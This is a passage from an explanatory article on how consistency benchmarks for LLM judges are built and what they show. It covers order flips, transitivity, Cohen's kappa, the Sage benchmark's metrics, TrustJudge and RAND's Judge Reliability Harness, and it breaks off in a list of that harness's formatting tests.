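# Benchmarks for the consistency of AI judgements: how they are built, what they show, and what happens when they are public

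## What does it mean for an AI judgement to be consistent?

An AI judge is an AI model, usually a large language model, used to compare two answers, mark a piece of work, check conduct against a rule or estimate the probability of an event. Most of the literature calls this practice LLM-as-a-judge, which *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) describes as employing language models "as evaluators for complex tasks". Developers adopted it because paying people to read thousands of answers is slow and expensive. A consistency benchmark tests whether a judge's verdicts agree with one another where they should. Consistency is a weaker requirement than correctness, but its main appeal is that one can often check it without knowing any correct answers.

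"Judge" means the combination of model, prompt and grading instructions. Changing the prompt can change the verdicts a good deal, so the same model with a different prompt can be, for practical purposes, a different judge. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare answers to ten maths questions, showing each pair in both orders. With the standard prompt, GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. When they had GPT-4 solve each problem first and put its solution into the prompt as a reference, the count fell to 3.

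### What judges return, and who relies on it

Some judges compare two answers to a question and pick the better one or declare a tie. Others score one answer at a time, often from 1 to 10. Zheng and colleagues describe the trade-off between these methods. Comparing every pair scales poorly because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. Scoring scales better, but it can miss small differences between two particular answers, and the scores may drift when the judge model changes.

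A judge can also decide whether a rule has been broken. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026), the judge reads an exchange between a user and an assistant and answers yes, no or unsure when asked whether it violates a rule or a set of rules. The output can also be a probability. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked language models how likely various future events were. A probability is a judgement too, though few people would call a forecaster a judge. Consistency tests for probabilities are unusually precise because probability theory determines which probabilities are compatible with each other.

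The harm inconsistency does depends on how the judgements are used. When a judge marks free-form answers on a benchmark, its inconsistency affects the score of the model being tested. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) used *Judge Reliability Harness*, a testing tool from the RAND Corporation, to test four judges on four benchmarks covering safety, persuasion, misuse and agentic behaviour. They found that no judge was reliable on all four. In their preliminary experiments, changes in formatting, wording or length were enough to cause inconsistent judgements.

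When a judge ranks models, a changed verdict can move one system above another, but how much this matters depends on which verdict changes. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) uses the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of turning pairwise results into a ranking. Each item has a strength, and the difference between two strengths determines the probability that one item beats the other. Under this model, a verdict between two nearly equal items is close to a coin toss, so changes tend to average out, whereas a changed verdict between a strong item and a weak one is real evidence of error. In the paper's extreme case, the small model Gemma-3-4B judged school texts that teachers had compared for readability. It kept its verdict in only 22% of pairs when the two texts were swapped, against 78% for GPT-5.4-nano, yet its final ranking matched the teachers' about as well (a correlation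 of 0.68 against 0.69).

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), the paper behind the Sage benchmark, mentions that AI judges are used to supply rewards in training as well as for evaluation. In training, a consistent bias, such as a preference for long answers, is probably worse than random noise, because the model is rewarded for writing long answers. When judges decide whether someone broke a rule, inconsistency can mean that two people do the same thing and only one gets a warning, a harm more familiar from human institutions.

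### Kinds of consistency

In the technical sense, an AI judge is consistent if its judgements agree with one another wherever a stated principle requires them to. Several such principles are in use, and a judge can satisfy one while failing another.

The simplest kind of consistency is returning the same verdict when given the identical input twice, just as a teacher who marks the same essay on Monday and again on Friday should give it the same mark. The degree to which a judge does this is its test-retest reliability. Language models fall short because they normally choose their words partly at random, to a degree controlled by a setting called temperature. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) compared 12 judge models over ten samples per rating and found that one rating in five, and often more, differed from the judge's most frequent score.

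In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models choose between the same two answers 50 times on each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority. The median task had a rate of 4% for one model and 6% for the other, but one reasoning task reached 56%. Yagubyan deliberately picked answers of nearly equal quality, so easier pairs would presumably give a lower average. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the answers between runs, so the average reflects both randomness and sensitivity to order.

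A judge should also ignore changes that don't matter, such as new formatting or a paraphrase. An invariance test makes such a change and checks that the verdict stays the same. Much of the work on preferences concerns the order of the two answers. If swapping them changes the winner, that is an order flip, and a judge that systematically favours one place in the order has a position bias. A judge that always picks the first answer will give the same verdict every time a comparison is repeated, but will flip on every pair when the answers are swapped.

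Consistency can also mean logical coherence among related judgements. For example, a judge who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C, a principle called transitivity. Someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to juice, but juice to tea, violates it. A judge that assesses compliance with each rule separately and with the whole set may also contradict itself, like a kitchen inspector who ticks every line of the checklist and then fails the kitchen. Probabilities are incoherent if those for mutually exclusive outcomes add up to more than 100%. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a forecaster that gives both the Democratic and the Republican party a 60% chance of winning the same presidential election.

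Finally, a judge's scores can conflict with its comparisons, as when a critic gives one film four stars and another three, then says the second was better. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) found such conflicts in 23.32% of pairs with Llama-3.1-70B as the judge. Their strict definition includes contradictions like the critic's, equal scores followed by a preference, and unequal scores followed by a tie. Equal scores are common on a five-point scale, and Wang and colleagues attribute much of the inconsistency to the coarse scale. Their baseline also ran each comparison in both orders and recorded a disagreement as a tie, so a preference that changed with the order could be counted as a conflict between scores and comparisons. This makes the two kinds of inconsistency harder to separate in the data.

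### Agreement with people, and Cohen's kappa

The kinds of consistency described so far compare a judge's verdicts with each other. Measuring agreement with people means comparing them with an outside standard, usually a set of reference labels, which are the verdicts a benchmark treats as correct. A judge can be consistent with itself without agreeing with anyone, and a judge that agrees with people most of the time can still reverse its verdicts on close calls, where people also disagree with each other.

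Raw agreement is a slippery number, because two raters who guess will agree fairly often. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of items on which the raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. If two raters agree on 85% of items and chance would give 50%, kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70, meaning their agreement is 70% of the way from chance to perfect. If both raters say "pass" nine times out of ten, chance agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the same 85% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.17.

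The 85% figure comes from Zheng and colleagues, who reported that, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of votes. The experts agreed with one another on 81%, and random judges would agree on half. When ties and order flips are included, GPT-4's agreement with the experts is 66% against a random baseline of 33%, which lowers kappa from 0.70 to about 0.49. (Both kappas are rough, since they use the baseline for random guessing rather than the raters' actual habits.) The experts' agreement with one another drops by a similar amount, so GPT-4 does not look worse than a person on either measure. But "85% agreement" sounds far more settled than a kappa of 0.49, so readers need to know how a percentage like this treats ties.

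### Reliability and validity

A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high is reliable, meaning that its readings are steady, but not valid, meaning that it does not measure what it is supposed to measure. It can still show whether a person has lost weight. Similarly, a judge that adds a point to every answer's score will still rank the answers correctly, but it will pass too many of them at a fixed pass mark.

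A scale stuck at 70 kilograms gives the same reading whether or not the weight on it changes. Steadiness under irrelevant changes therefore doesn't show that a judge is valid. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove that this steadiness is independent of responsiveness to relevant changes. The judges they selected for steadiness averaged 0.945 on steadiness and 0.319 on responsiveness. In *Reliability without Validity*, a study of 21 judges, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) likewise call repeatability necessary but insufficient for validity.

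A reliability statistic may also describe the test material more than the judge. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-element checklists, then computed a standard coefficient of internal consistency, which reflects how similarly the elements of a checklist sort the answers. The coefficient was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for error-free verdicts, so it mostly reflected the answers rather than the judge's reliability.

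Zhu's material also shows the use of a calibration suite, which is a set of items with known or agreed verdicts that somebody uses to adjust a particular judge or interpret its scores. It works like putting a 20-kilogram weight on a bathroom scale, seeing 22, and subtracting two from later readings. A benchmark puts the same items before many judges to compare them, and one set of items can serve both purposes. Zhu had built the answers himself, so he knew which elements each one contained. The judge accepted 10.4% of the absent elements and rejected only 0.1% of the present ones. On this material, then, a "no" from this judge is close to conclusive, while a "yes" deserves some suspicion. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so the judge's owner can see where to start rewriting.

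### Where the tests came from

Later benchmarks followed the pattern of two papers from June 2023. In one, Zheng and colleagues built MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions with follow-ups, and collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, to measure how well AI judges agreed with them. They also tested whether a judge changed its verdict when it saw the same two answers in the opposite order, using pairs of similar answers generated by GPT-3.5. GPT-4 kept its verdict in 65.0% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2% and Claude-v1 in 23.8%. The test was hard, since even people could not always tell the answers apart. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5%, but Zheng and colleagues declined to make this the default, partly because of the cost and partly because "high consistency may not imply high accuracy".

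*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) addresses a different problem, which is how to evaluate a model when nobody can supply the right answer, either because the model is better than any person or because the truth lies in the future. It proposes finding sets of questions whose true answers must be related in a known way, and checking whether the model's answers are related in that way too. For example, if a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. A violation proves that at least one of the answers is wrong, but not which one. Software engineers already used a version of this idea, called metamorphic testing, which checks relations between several runs of a program. Fluri and colleagues extended it to questions whose true answers are unavailable,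 rather than just difficult to obtain.

Researchers have tested the consistency of AI judgements in chess, forecasting and legal decisions. Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays far better than any human, should give a position without pawns or castling the same value when the board is rotated or mirrored. On a scale from −1 to 1, its valuations differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of 200,000 such positions, and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. GPT-3.5-turbo made bail decisions on 1,560 suspects, and in 78 cases it denied bail where it would have granted it to the same suspect with a worse criminal record. An amateur can recognise either mistake without playing chess at that level or knowing the right bail decision.

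Consistency checks can expose errors but cannot prove that there are none, as Fluri and colleagues acknowledge. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes their negation check (the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%), their paraphrase check and their check on Bayes' rule, all without knowing anything about the events. Paleka and colleagues later extended the list to ten rules, and the forecaster fails at least one of them. That rule requires the probability of one event, multiplied by the probability of a second given the first, to equal the probability of both. The forecaster's answers multiply to 25%, but it gives 50% as the probability of both.

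## How can preferences be tested without an answer key?

Anyone can spot an order flip or a circular preference without knowing which answer is better. Sage, the benchmark from *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (December 2025), tests for both without human labels. It scores them separately, but the two scores overlap far more than their descriptions suggest.

### How Sage works

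Sage has 650 questions, most of them from RewardBench 2, an existing benchmark with labelled answers, and the rest from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Each question has six answers, which make 15 pairs. The judge sees each pair in both orders, so a full run takes 650 × 15 × 2 = 19,500 judgements. For each one, the judge is instructed to explain its reasoning and then pick the better answer or declare a tie. Sage's developers say a run costs less than $7 with a cheap commercial model, and they estimate that people would need about 100 days and $82,000 to do the same work.

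Every question has an easy and a hard set of six answers. The easy set comes from six models of very different ability, from Gemini 2.5 Pro down to Llama 3.2 1B, while Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the whole hard set. The two sets correspond to two uses of judges. A leaderboard compares different models, and the gap between a strong model and a weak one is usually visible. In reinforcement learning, or when a program generates several drafts and keeps the best, the judge compares attempts by a single model, which tend to be about equally good. Twenty graduate-level researchers took 7.3 minutes per comparison on the easy set and 10.4 minutes on the hard one.

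The hard set might be hard only because of a quirk in Gemini's writing. Sage's developers checked this by having Qwen3-235B write a parallel set. The judge Qwen3-4B was inconsistent on nearly the same share of pairs in both, 0.388 in the original and 0.386 in the parallel set. This doesn't settle whether Gemini judges, which ranked highest, have an advantage when comparing answers from their own model family.

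### The two formulas

Let $y_{ij}$ be the verdict when answer $i$ comes first and answer $j$ second. It is 1 if the judge prefers $i$, −1 if it prefers $j$, and 0 for a tie. If the order makes no difference, then $y_{ij} = -y_{ji}$. Intra-Pair Instability (IPI) is the share of pairs for which this fails:

$$\mathrm{IPI} = \frac{1}{\binom{n}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \mathbb{I}(y_{ij} \neq -y_{ji})$$

The symbol $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, and $n$ is 6. IPI counts pairs where the judge picks a different winner when the order is swapped, and pairs where it declares a tie in one order and a winner in the other. Here, "flipped" means either case.

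Weak Total Order Violation (TOV) is the smallest number of verdicts that one would have to change to get a coherent ranking, with ties allowed:

$$\mathrm{TOV} = \min_{O} \sum_{i \neq j} \mathbb{I}(y_{ij} \neq p_{ij})$$

Here $O$ is a candidate ranking and $p_{ij}$ is the verdict that $O$ implies. The sum covers both orders of every pair, which matters a good deal.

If a judge prefers answer A to B, B to C and C to A, and each verdict stays the same when the order of the pair is swapped, IPI is 0. The smallest change that gives a coherent ranking is to reverse one of the three preferences, such as C over A. Calling all three answers equal would mean changing six verdicts. The judge preferred C to A twice, once in each order, and the formula counts both verdicts, so TOV is 2. TOV is used because it can detect this kind of contradiction, which IPI misses.

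If the judge picks whichever of A and B is shown first, its two verdicts contradict each other, so no ranking can agree with both and at least one verdict has to change. The same is true of every flipped pair, so TOV is never less than the number of flipped pairs, which is 15 times IPI when there are six answers. Sage's illustration has four answers and three flipped pairs, and its TOV is 3, the minimum.

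If the six answers have a true ranking, ties included, then TOV is the smallest number of mistakes the judge could have made in its 30 verdicts on a question. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average of 4.079 on the hard set means that at least 13.6% of its verdicts were wrong, though nobody can tell which ones.

### What would a random judge score?

An IPI of 0.25 means little without something to compare it with. A judge that tosses a coin and never declares a tie gets 1/2, because its second verdict contradicts its first half the time. If it chooses at random among first, second and tie, there are nine equally likely combinations of verdicts, and only three are consistent, so its IPI is 2/3. A judge that always picks the first answer gets 1, the worst possible score, and a TOV of 15. (One that always declares a tie gets a perfect 0 on both.)

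Randomness alone cannot push IPI above 2/3. Suppose the order of the answers has no effect on a judge, which prefers $i$, prefers $j$ or declares a tie with probabilities $a$, $b$ and $c$. Its verdicts on the two orders then agree with probability $a^2 + b^2 + c^2$, which is at least 1/3. Some small models exceed the 2/3 limit on Sage's hard set. Mistral-7B-Instruct scores 0.765 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 0.815, so the order must be influencing their verdicts.

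Scores in the middle are harder to interpret. A judge with an IPI of 0.5 might be choosing at random, with even odds, on every pair, or it might be consistent on half the pairs and always pick the first answer on the rest. Counting how often each position wins would tell the two apart. The right remedy depends on the cause. Repeating each comparison and taking the majority verdict helps if a judge's random verdicts lean towards one of the answers. It doesn't help if the odds are even, because the majority is then random too, or if the judge always picks the first answer.

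Randomness seems to be a small part of the problem, at least for Qwen3-4B. Sage's developers varied the model's temperature from 0.1, where it nearly always chooses the most likely word, to 0.9, and its IPI on the hard set stayed between 0.378 and 0.379. If random word choice caused most of the flips, there should have been fewer at 0.1.

### How the models did

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* reports results for 13 general-purpose models from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are more useful for understanding the test than for assessing the judges now in use. The table shows eight of these models and a group of graduate students who judged a sample of 50 questions. The last two columns, calculated from the published scores, split TOV into the minimum that the flipped pairs must cause and the remainder.

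| Judge | IPI, easy | IPI, hard | TOV, hard | 15 × IPI, hard | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.072 | 0.250 | 4.079 | 3.750 | 0.329 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.087 | 0.269 | 4.350 | 4.035 | 0.315 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.098 | 0.331 | 5.183 | 4.965 | 0.218 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.143 | 0.436 | 6.700 | 6.540 | 0.160 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.160 | 0.460 | 7.756 | 6.900 | 0.856 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.279 | 0.464 | 7.687 | 6.960 | 0.727 |
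| GPT-4o mini | 0.164 | 0.502 | 7.865 | 7.530 | 0.335 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.221 | 0.573 | 8.869 | 8.595 | 0.274 |
| Graduate students | 0.145 | 0.332 | 6.523 | 4.980 | 1.543 |

Every model did much worse on the hard set. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of them, was inconsistent on 7% of the easy pairs and 25% of the hard ones. The paper's abstract says that GPT-5 also fails in "nearly a quarter of difficult cases", but the figure for GPT-5-Chat in the results is 43.6%.

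TOV adds little to IPI, as the remainder column shows. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, flipped pairs account for 3.75 of the 4.079 changes. Across all 13 models, they account for 89% to 98% of TOV on the hard set. The two scores also rank the models in the same order, except for three whose IPIs are within 0.007 of each other. A model's IPI therefore predicts its TOV quite well, so in practice Sage mostly tests for order flips.

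The remainder is also not a clean measure of circular preferences. When a judge flips on a pair, for instance by picking the first answer both times, ranking either answer higher contradicts one of its two verdicts, so both rankings fit equally well. A judge that flips more therefore has fewer firm preferences that could contradict each other, and GPT-5-Chat's small remainder may partly reflect its many flips. A better test would count cycles only among pairs where the judge's verdict is stable, and report how many sets of three answers that leaves.

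### Do rubrics, panels and debates help?

Sage's developers suspect that judges change their criteria between pairs of answers to the same question, a behaviour they call situational preference. To test this, they had a judge write one set of criteria for each question and use it for all 15 pairs. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, IPI on the hard set fell from 0.427 to 0.358 and TOV from 6.726 to 5.988. Letting the model reason for longer reduced IPI much less, to 0.413 at the medium setting and 0.416 at the high one.

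The rubric clearly helps, but the numbers fit the proposed explanation poorly. If the judge's criteria shift from pair to pair, the most obvious result is a cycle, in which it prefers A to B for accuracy, B to C for brevity and C to A for style. Holding the criteria fixed should then reduce cycles in particular. Instead, the number of flipped pairs fell, while the remainder rose from 0.32 to 0.62. Some of that rise is probably an artefact, since a judge that flips less has more firm preferences that can conflict. Still, the fixed rubric more likely helps by making the judge less sensitive to order, and whether it also makes preferences less circular remains open.

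Panels of three models, which judge separately and pool their verdicts, give small gains in consistency. A panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B had an IPI of 0.067 on the easy set and 0.245 on the hard one, compared with 0.072 and 0.250 for Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. A panel of weaker models improved on its best member by 13% on the easy set and 4% on the hard one. On these numbers, choosing a better judge improves consistency far more than adding two more judges.

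Debate mostly made judgements less consistent. In ChatEval, the debate system tested on Sage, several copies of one model argue in roles such as critic, psychologist and scientist before reaching a verdict. With Qwen3-4B, IPI rose from 0.129 to 0.334 on the easy set and from 0.386 to 0.651 on the hard one. Using fewer rounds, different roles or simultaneous speeches didn't fix this. With Qwen3-30B, debate lowered IPI on the hard set from 0.649 to 0.518, but only compared with a version of the test in which the model gives its verdict without any explanation. When the model explains itself first, as in the main experiment, its IPI is 0.413 without debate.

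One transcript suggests how this happens. The first debater falsely declared that there was no scientific evidence that the Chicxulub impact had produced tektites, a kind of natural glass. The other two accepted this and spent their turns finding further reasons to prefer the wrong answer. If the outcome depends on who makes the first confident claim, two debates about the same pair can end differently.

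Training a model specifically to judge usually reduced flips. Skywork-Critic, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained this way, had an IPI of 0.440 on the hard set, against 0.573 for the original. JudgeLRM-3B got worse with training, and its IPI rose from 0.687 to 0.757. Sage's developers blame its training data, where they found a score of 2 for a correct one-word answer and a score of 4 for a jumble of irrelevant questions.

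### What did the human baseline measure?

On the hard set, the graduate students' IPI was 0.332, and only three of the 13 models did better. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* takes this as evidence that human annotation is an unreliable gold standard. But Sage's developers gave the two orders of each pair to different students. This was a sensible precaution, because a student might remember an earlier verdict, whereas a model starts afresh with each prompt. However, it means that the students' score can reflect disagreement between people as well as inconsistency in one person's judgements.

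A model whose verdict flips has contradicted itself, whereas a flip among the students means that two people disagreed. A group of people who never contradict themselves would still get a high IPI and a high TOV if some of them like short answers and others like thorough ones. The students' remainder of 1.54 is higher than any model's, as one would expect from a ranking that combines different people's opinions.

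So the baseline supports only the narrower conclusion that one person's verdict on a close pair is weak evidence of what another person would say. That is a problem for benchmarks that use a single person's vote as the reference label. But the baseline doesn't show that people are as inconsistent as the models. Researchers could test this by showing the same person the same pair in both orders, some weeks apart, or by treating the models like the students and giving each order to a different model.

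### Can the choice of opponent change a ranking?

Circular preferences matter most when somebody turns comparisons into a ranking. AlpacaEval, a popular leaderboard, compares every model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model and ranks the models by how often they win. This needs fewer comparisons than testing every pair of models, but it assumes transitivity. If A does better than B against the baseline, A should also beat B directly and still rank above B with a different baseline.

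In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had a judge compare answers from 20 models, showing it each pair in both orders and averaging its preferences. They then counted how often its preferences among three models' answers to an instruction were non-transitive, meaning that they formed a cycle (A over B, B over C, and C over A). With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, this happened for 4.0% of instructions when the models were clearly different in ability and 8.5% when they were similar. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, it happened for 21% to 23% of instructions, however different the models were. Random choices would give 25%, because two of the eight possible outcomes of three comparisons are cycles, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was not much better than chance on this measure.

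Position bias explains part of this. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, swapping the order of the answers changed at least one of the three preferences on over 96% of instructions. But GPT-4-Turbo had some non-transitive preferences even on instructions where the swap changed none of the three. Xu and colleagues compare these cases to rock-paper-scissors, where each answer beats another on a different point. They also found that asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but increased non-transitivity, so a benchmark needs to measure the two separately, which Sage's TOV does not do.

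Averaging over many instructions removes most of these contradictions. Xu and colleagues found no cycles among the 20 models' overall win rates, but a subtler inconsistency remained. GPT-4-Turbo's answers won 50% of the time against GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o's won 68% of the time against Claude 3 Opus's. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 50% win rate means that GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o are equally strong, so GPT-4-Turbo should also beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%.

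Small deviations like this can reorder a close leaderboard. When each of the 20 models in turn served as the baseline, only 20% of the models kept the same position in all 20 rankings. On average, two rankings agreed on 61% of positions. These figures probably overstate the effect of non-transitivity, because two nearly equal models can swap places by chance, and one swap changes two positions.

As a remedy, Xu and colleagues propose a round-robin tournament, in which every model is compared with every other and a Bradley-Terry model estimates their strengths from the results. This raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, from 81.4% to 85.4%. Correcting for the judge's preference for long answers alone raised it to 95.0%, and both corrections together raised it to 96.4%. The choice of baseline is therefore a source of error, but length bias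 was a larger one on AlpacaEval.

A round robin also requires many comparisons, since adding a model to a list of 20 means comparing it with all 20. A shorter version works like a binary search, comparing the new model with models near its estimated level. It needs only about five opponents and gave nearly identical results.

### Ties, and scores that contradict comparisons

In the TrustJudge study, Wang and colleagues count two kinds of transitivity violation. In the first, a judge prefers A to B and B to C, but prefers C to A or calls A and C equal. In the second, the judge calls A and B equal, and B and C equal, but prefers A to C. Among groups of five answers, the share with at least one violation was 15.2% for Llama-3.1-70B, 24.3% for GPT-4o and 54.7% for Llama-3.2-3B. For groups of four, Llama-3.1-70B's rate was 7.2%. Rates for groups of different sizes aren't comparable, because a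 group of five contains ten sets of three and a group of four contains only four.

Most of the violations came from ties, and it's debatable whether these violations are errors. Someone tasting coffee may be unable to tell one spoonful of sugar from one and a half, or one and a half from two, and still notice the difference between one and two. They would honestly report two ties and one preference. A judge that can't detect small differences will do the same, and a rule that counts this pattern as a violation penalises the judge for reporting uncertainty.

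Wang and colleagues' baseline records an order flip as a tie, which makes such patterns more common. Suppose the judge consistently prefers A to C but flips on the closer pairs, A against B and B against C. The baseline then records A as tied with B, B as tied with C, and A as better than C. This counts as a violation even though the judge may have a sensible ranking. Some of the reported non-transitivity therefore comes from order flipping, as in Sage.

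TrustJudge's remedy is to add up the probability the judge gives each outcome over both orders and choose the largest, so a flip no longer automatically becomes a tie. If the judge narrowly prefers A in one order and strongly prefers B in the other, it has given more support to B. Violations in groups of five fell from 15.2% to 4.4% for Llama-3.1-70B, and from 54.7% to 17.8% for Llama-3.2-3B. Agreement with the human-checked verdicts also rose, from 80.4% to 81.6% for the 70B model and from 72.1% to 78.9% for the 3B model. A tie counts as wrong when the reference has a winner, so part of that gain may come from declaring fewer ties.

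A similar change reduces conflicts between scores and comparisons. TrustJudge has the judge mark out of 100 instead of five, and averages the possible marks, weighted by their probabilities, rather than taking a single mark. For Llama-3.1-70B, the conflict rate dropped from 23.3% to 14.9%. The study counts equal scores as a conflict if the judge prefers one answer when comparing the two. Equal scores are rare under this method, so part of the drop also follows automatically from the way scores are calculated.

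Sage includes a similar test, and its results suggest that consistency is not a single quality. Sage has each judge score every answer twice, averages the scores, and checks whether the higher-scoring answer also won the direct comparison. On the hard set, GPT-5-Chat did best, at 41.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the fewest order flips, came eighth of 13 with 32.5%, while Llama 3.1 8B, which had the most, came third with 40.3%. Equal scores probably explain many of the failures, since six answers from one model often deserve about the same mark. Even so, a good IPI gives developers no reason to expect a judge's scores to match its comparisons.

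### Can a low average hide cycles?

Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, argue that average rates of non-transitivity are misleadingly reassuring. They had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 news articles for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Eight summaries form 56 sets of three. Depending on the judge and the criterion, only 0.8% to 4.1% of these sets formed cycles, but between 33% and 67% of the articles had at least one.

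Even rare cycles will turn up in many articles, because each article has 56 sets that could be cycles. If 0.8% of sets were cycles, scattered at random, about 36% of articles would have at least one. Llama-3.1-70B had that 0.8% rate when judging coherence, and 33% of articles had at least one cycle. In this case, the share of affected articles adds almost no information beyond the average rate.

Mistral-Small differs in that its cycles were concentrated in fewer articles. Its 4.1% cycle rate on coherence would have affected about 90% of articles if the cycles had been scattered at random, but it affected only 50%. In the worst article, 17 of the 56 sets of three were cycles. The maximum for eight items is 20, so the judge had hardly any ranking for that article. An average over articles hides this, which matters little when ranking summarisation systems over thousands of articles, but a great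 deal when using the judge to pick the best summary of that one.

Strong position bias can also make a judge look more transitive on this test unless the order of the answers is swapped. The judges had to answer A or B, with no option to declare a tie, and Gupta and Kumar do not mention swapping the order. If the summaries always appeared in the same sequence, a judge that picked the first one every time would prefer summary 1 to all the others and summary 2 to all the later ones. Its ranking would be perfectly transitive, but the same judge would get the worst possible IPI on Sage.

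Gupta and Kumar also tried to repair the cycles by reversing as few preferences as possible before ranking the eight systems. Overall, this brought the rankings no closer to the human ones. Mistral-Small's ranking for coherence agreed with the human ranking on 15 of the 28 pairs of systems both before and after the repair, about what guessing would give.

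## How do tests check that a judge reacts only to what matters?

Invariance tests make changes that a judge should ignore, such as swapping two answers, adding blank lines or paraphrasing the text, and check that the verdict stays the same. But a judge that gives every essay four out of six passes all of these tests. Developers therefore also need sensitivity tests, which make a change that matters, such as adding a factual error, and check that the verdict changes.

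Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, borrowed this pairing from software testing and applied it to language models. One of the systems they tested was Google's commercial tool for classifying text as positive or negative. In two tests that didn't require labelled data, they altered tweets sent to airlines. Replacing one place name with another changed the classification in 20.8% of cases. Adding an insult such as "You are lame" made the tool rate the tweet as noticeably more positive in 34.6% of cases.

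Older essay-marking programs reacted too little to some changes in an essay and too much to others. *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems* (2020) describes tests of five programs on deliberately altered essays, in which two programs barely changed their scores. Singla (2021), in *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*, found that a few words could determine a score regardless of context, so rewriting the rest of the essay had little effect. But adding a few words that the program associated with a particular score could change the result a lot.

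### One essay in four versions

Suppose a teacher marks an essay on the causes of the First World War for accuracy and quality of argument, and gives it four out of six. The table shows how a judge using the same criteria should mark four altered versions.

| Version | Change | Expected mark |
|---|---|---|
| Reformatted | Extra blank lines between paragraphs | 4 |
| Paraphrased | The same claims in different words | 4, if the new wording is no better or worse |
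| Lengthened | The same claims in more words | 4 if the extra words add nothing and the criteria don't penalise padding |
| Made wrong | The war now starts before the assassination in Sarajevo | Below 4 |

A judge that always gives a mark of four fails only on the essay with the error, and one that lowers its mark after any change passes only on that essay. To pass on all four essays, a judge has to read them.

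The expected verdict depends on the criteria as well as on the edit. Ludwick and Hsiao (2026), in *SANE*, point out that adding relevant detail should lower a score for concision, but raise a score for coverage if that detail was missing. Formatting doesn't affect whether a summary is faithful to its source, but it does affect whether a letter looks professional. Even reversing a claim can be irrelevant, since an essay in favour of school uniforms deserves the same mark for argument as an equally good essay against them.

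### Why two scores are better than one

Chen and colleagues define steadiness as the share of irrelevant edits that leave a judge's verdict unchanged, and responsiveness as the share of relevant edits that change it. A judge that never changes its verdict scores 1 for steadiness and 0 for responsiveness, and one that changes it after every edit scores the reverse. Neither judge is useful, but both average 0.5, so Chen and colleagues report the two scores separately. They found judges far steadier than they were responsive.

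Chen and colleagues asked AI judges to decide whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence. To make the comparison fair, they collected graded scores and set each judge's cut-off so that it kept its verdict after at least 90% of irrelevant edits. Llama 4 Scout kept its verdict after 97.9% of irrelevant edits but changed it after only 9.3% of relevant ones. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 91.7% and 56.1%. An invariance test, which uses only irrelevant edits, would therefore make Llama 4 Scout look like the better judge.

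The judges also reacted to some changes more often than others. On average, they changed their verdict 44.5% of the time when an edit strengthened a quantifier, such as from "some" to "most". When an edit removed a hedge such as "may", they did so only 21.0% of the time, although most of the human readers had recognised that each of these edits made the claim stronger. A sensitivity test that uses only obvious errors would miss this weakness.

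### How the Judge Reliability Harness works

RAND's Judge Reliability Harness automates both kinds of test. Dev and colleagues released it as free software in February 2026, and their paper on it followed in March.

A run starts with an existing benchmark, which the user supplies as a table of requests, responses and expected verdicts. The expected verdicts are usually human labels. According to RAND's *User Guide*, if the benchmark has none, the harness can have the judge mark the original responses and treat those marks as correct.

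A language model then writes the altered responses. RAND's *Reliability Tests* lists the available changes:

- A label flip rewrites a response so that it contradicts the original, for instance by making a harmful answer harmless, while keeping the topic and tone.
- Three formatting tests add blank lines, scatter extra spaces within sentences, or indent lines.
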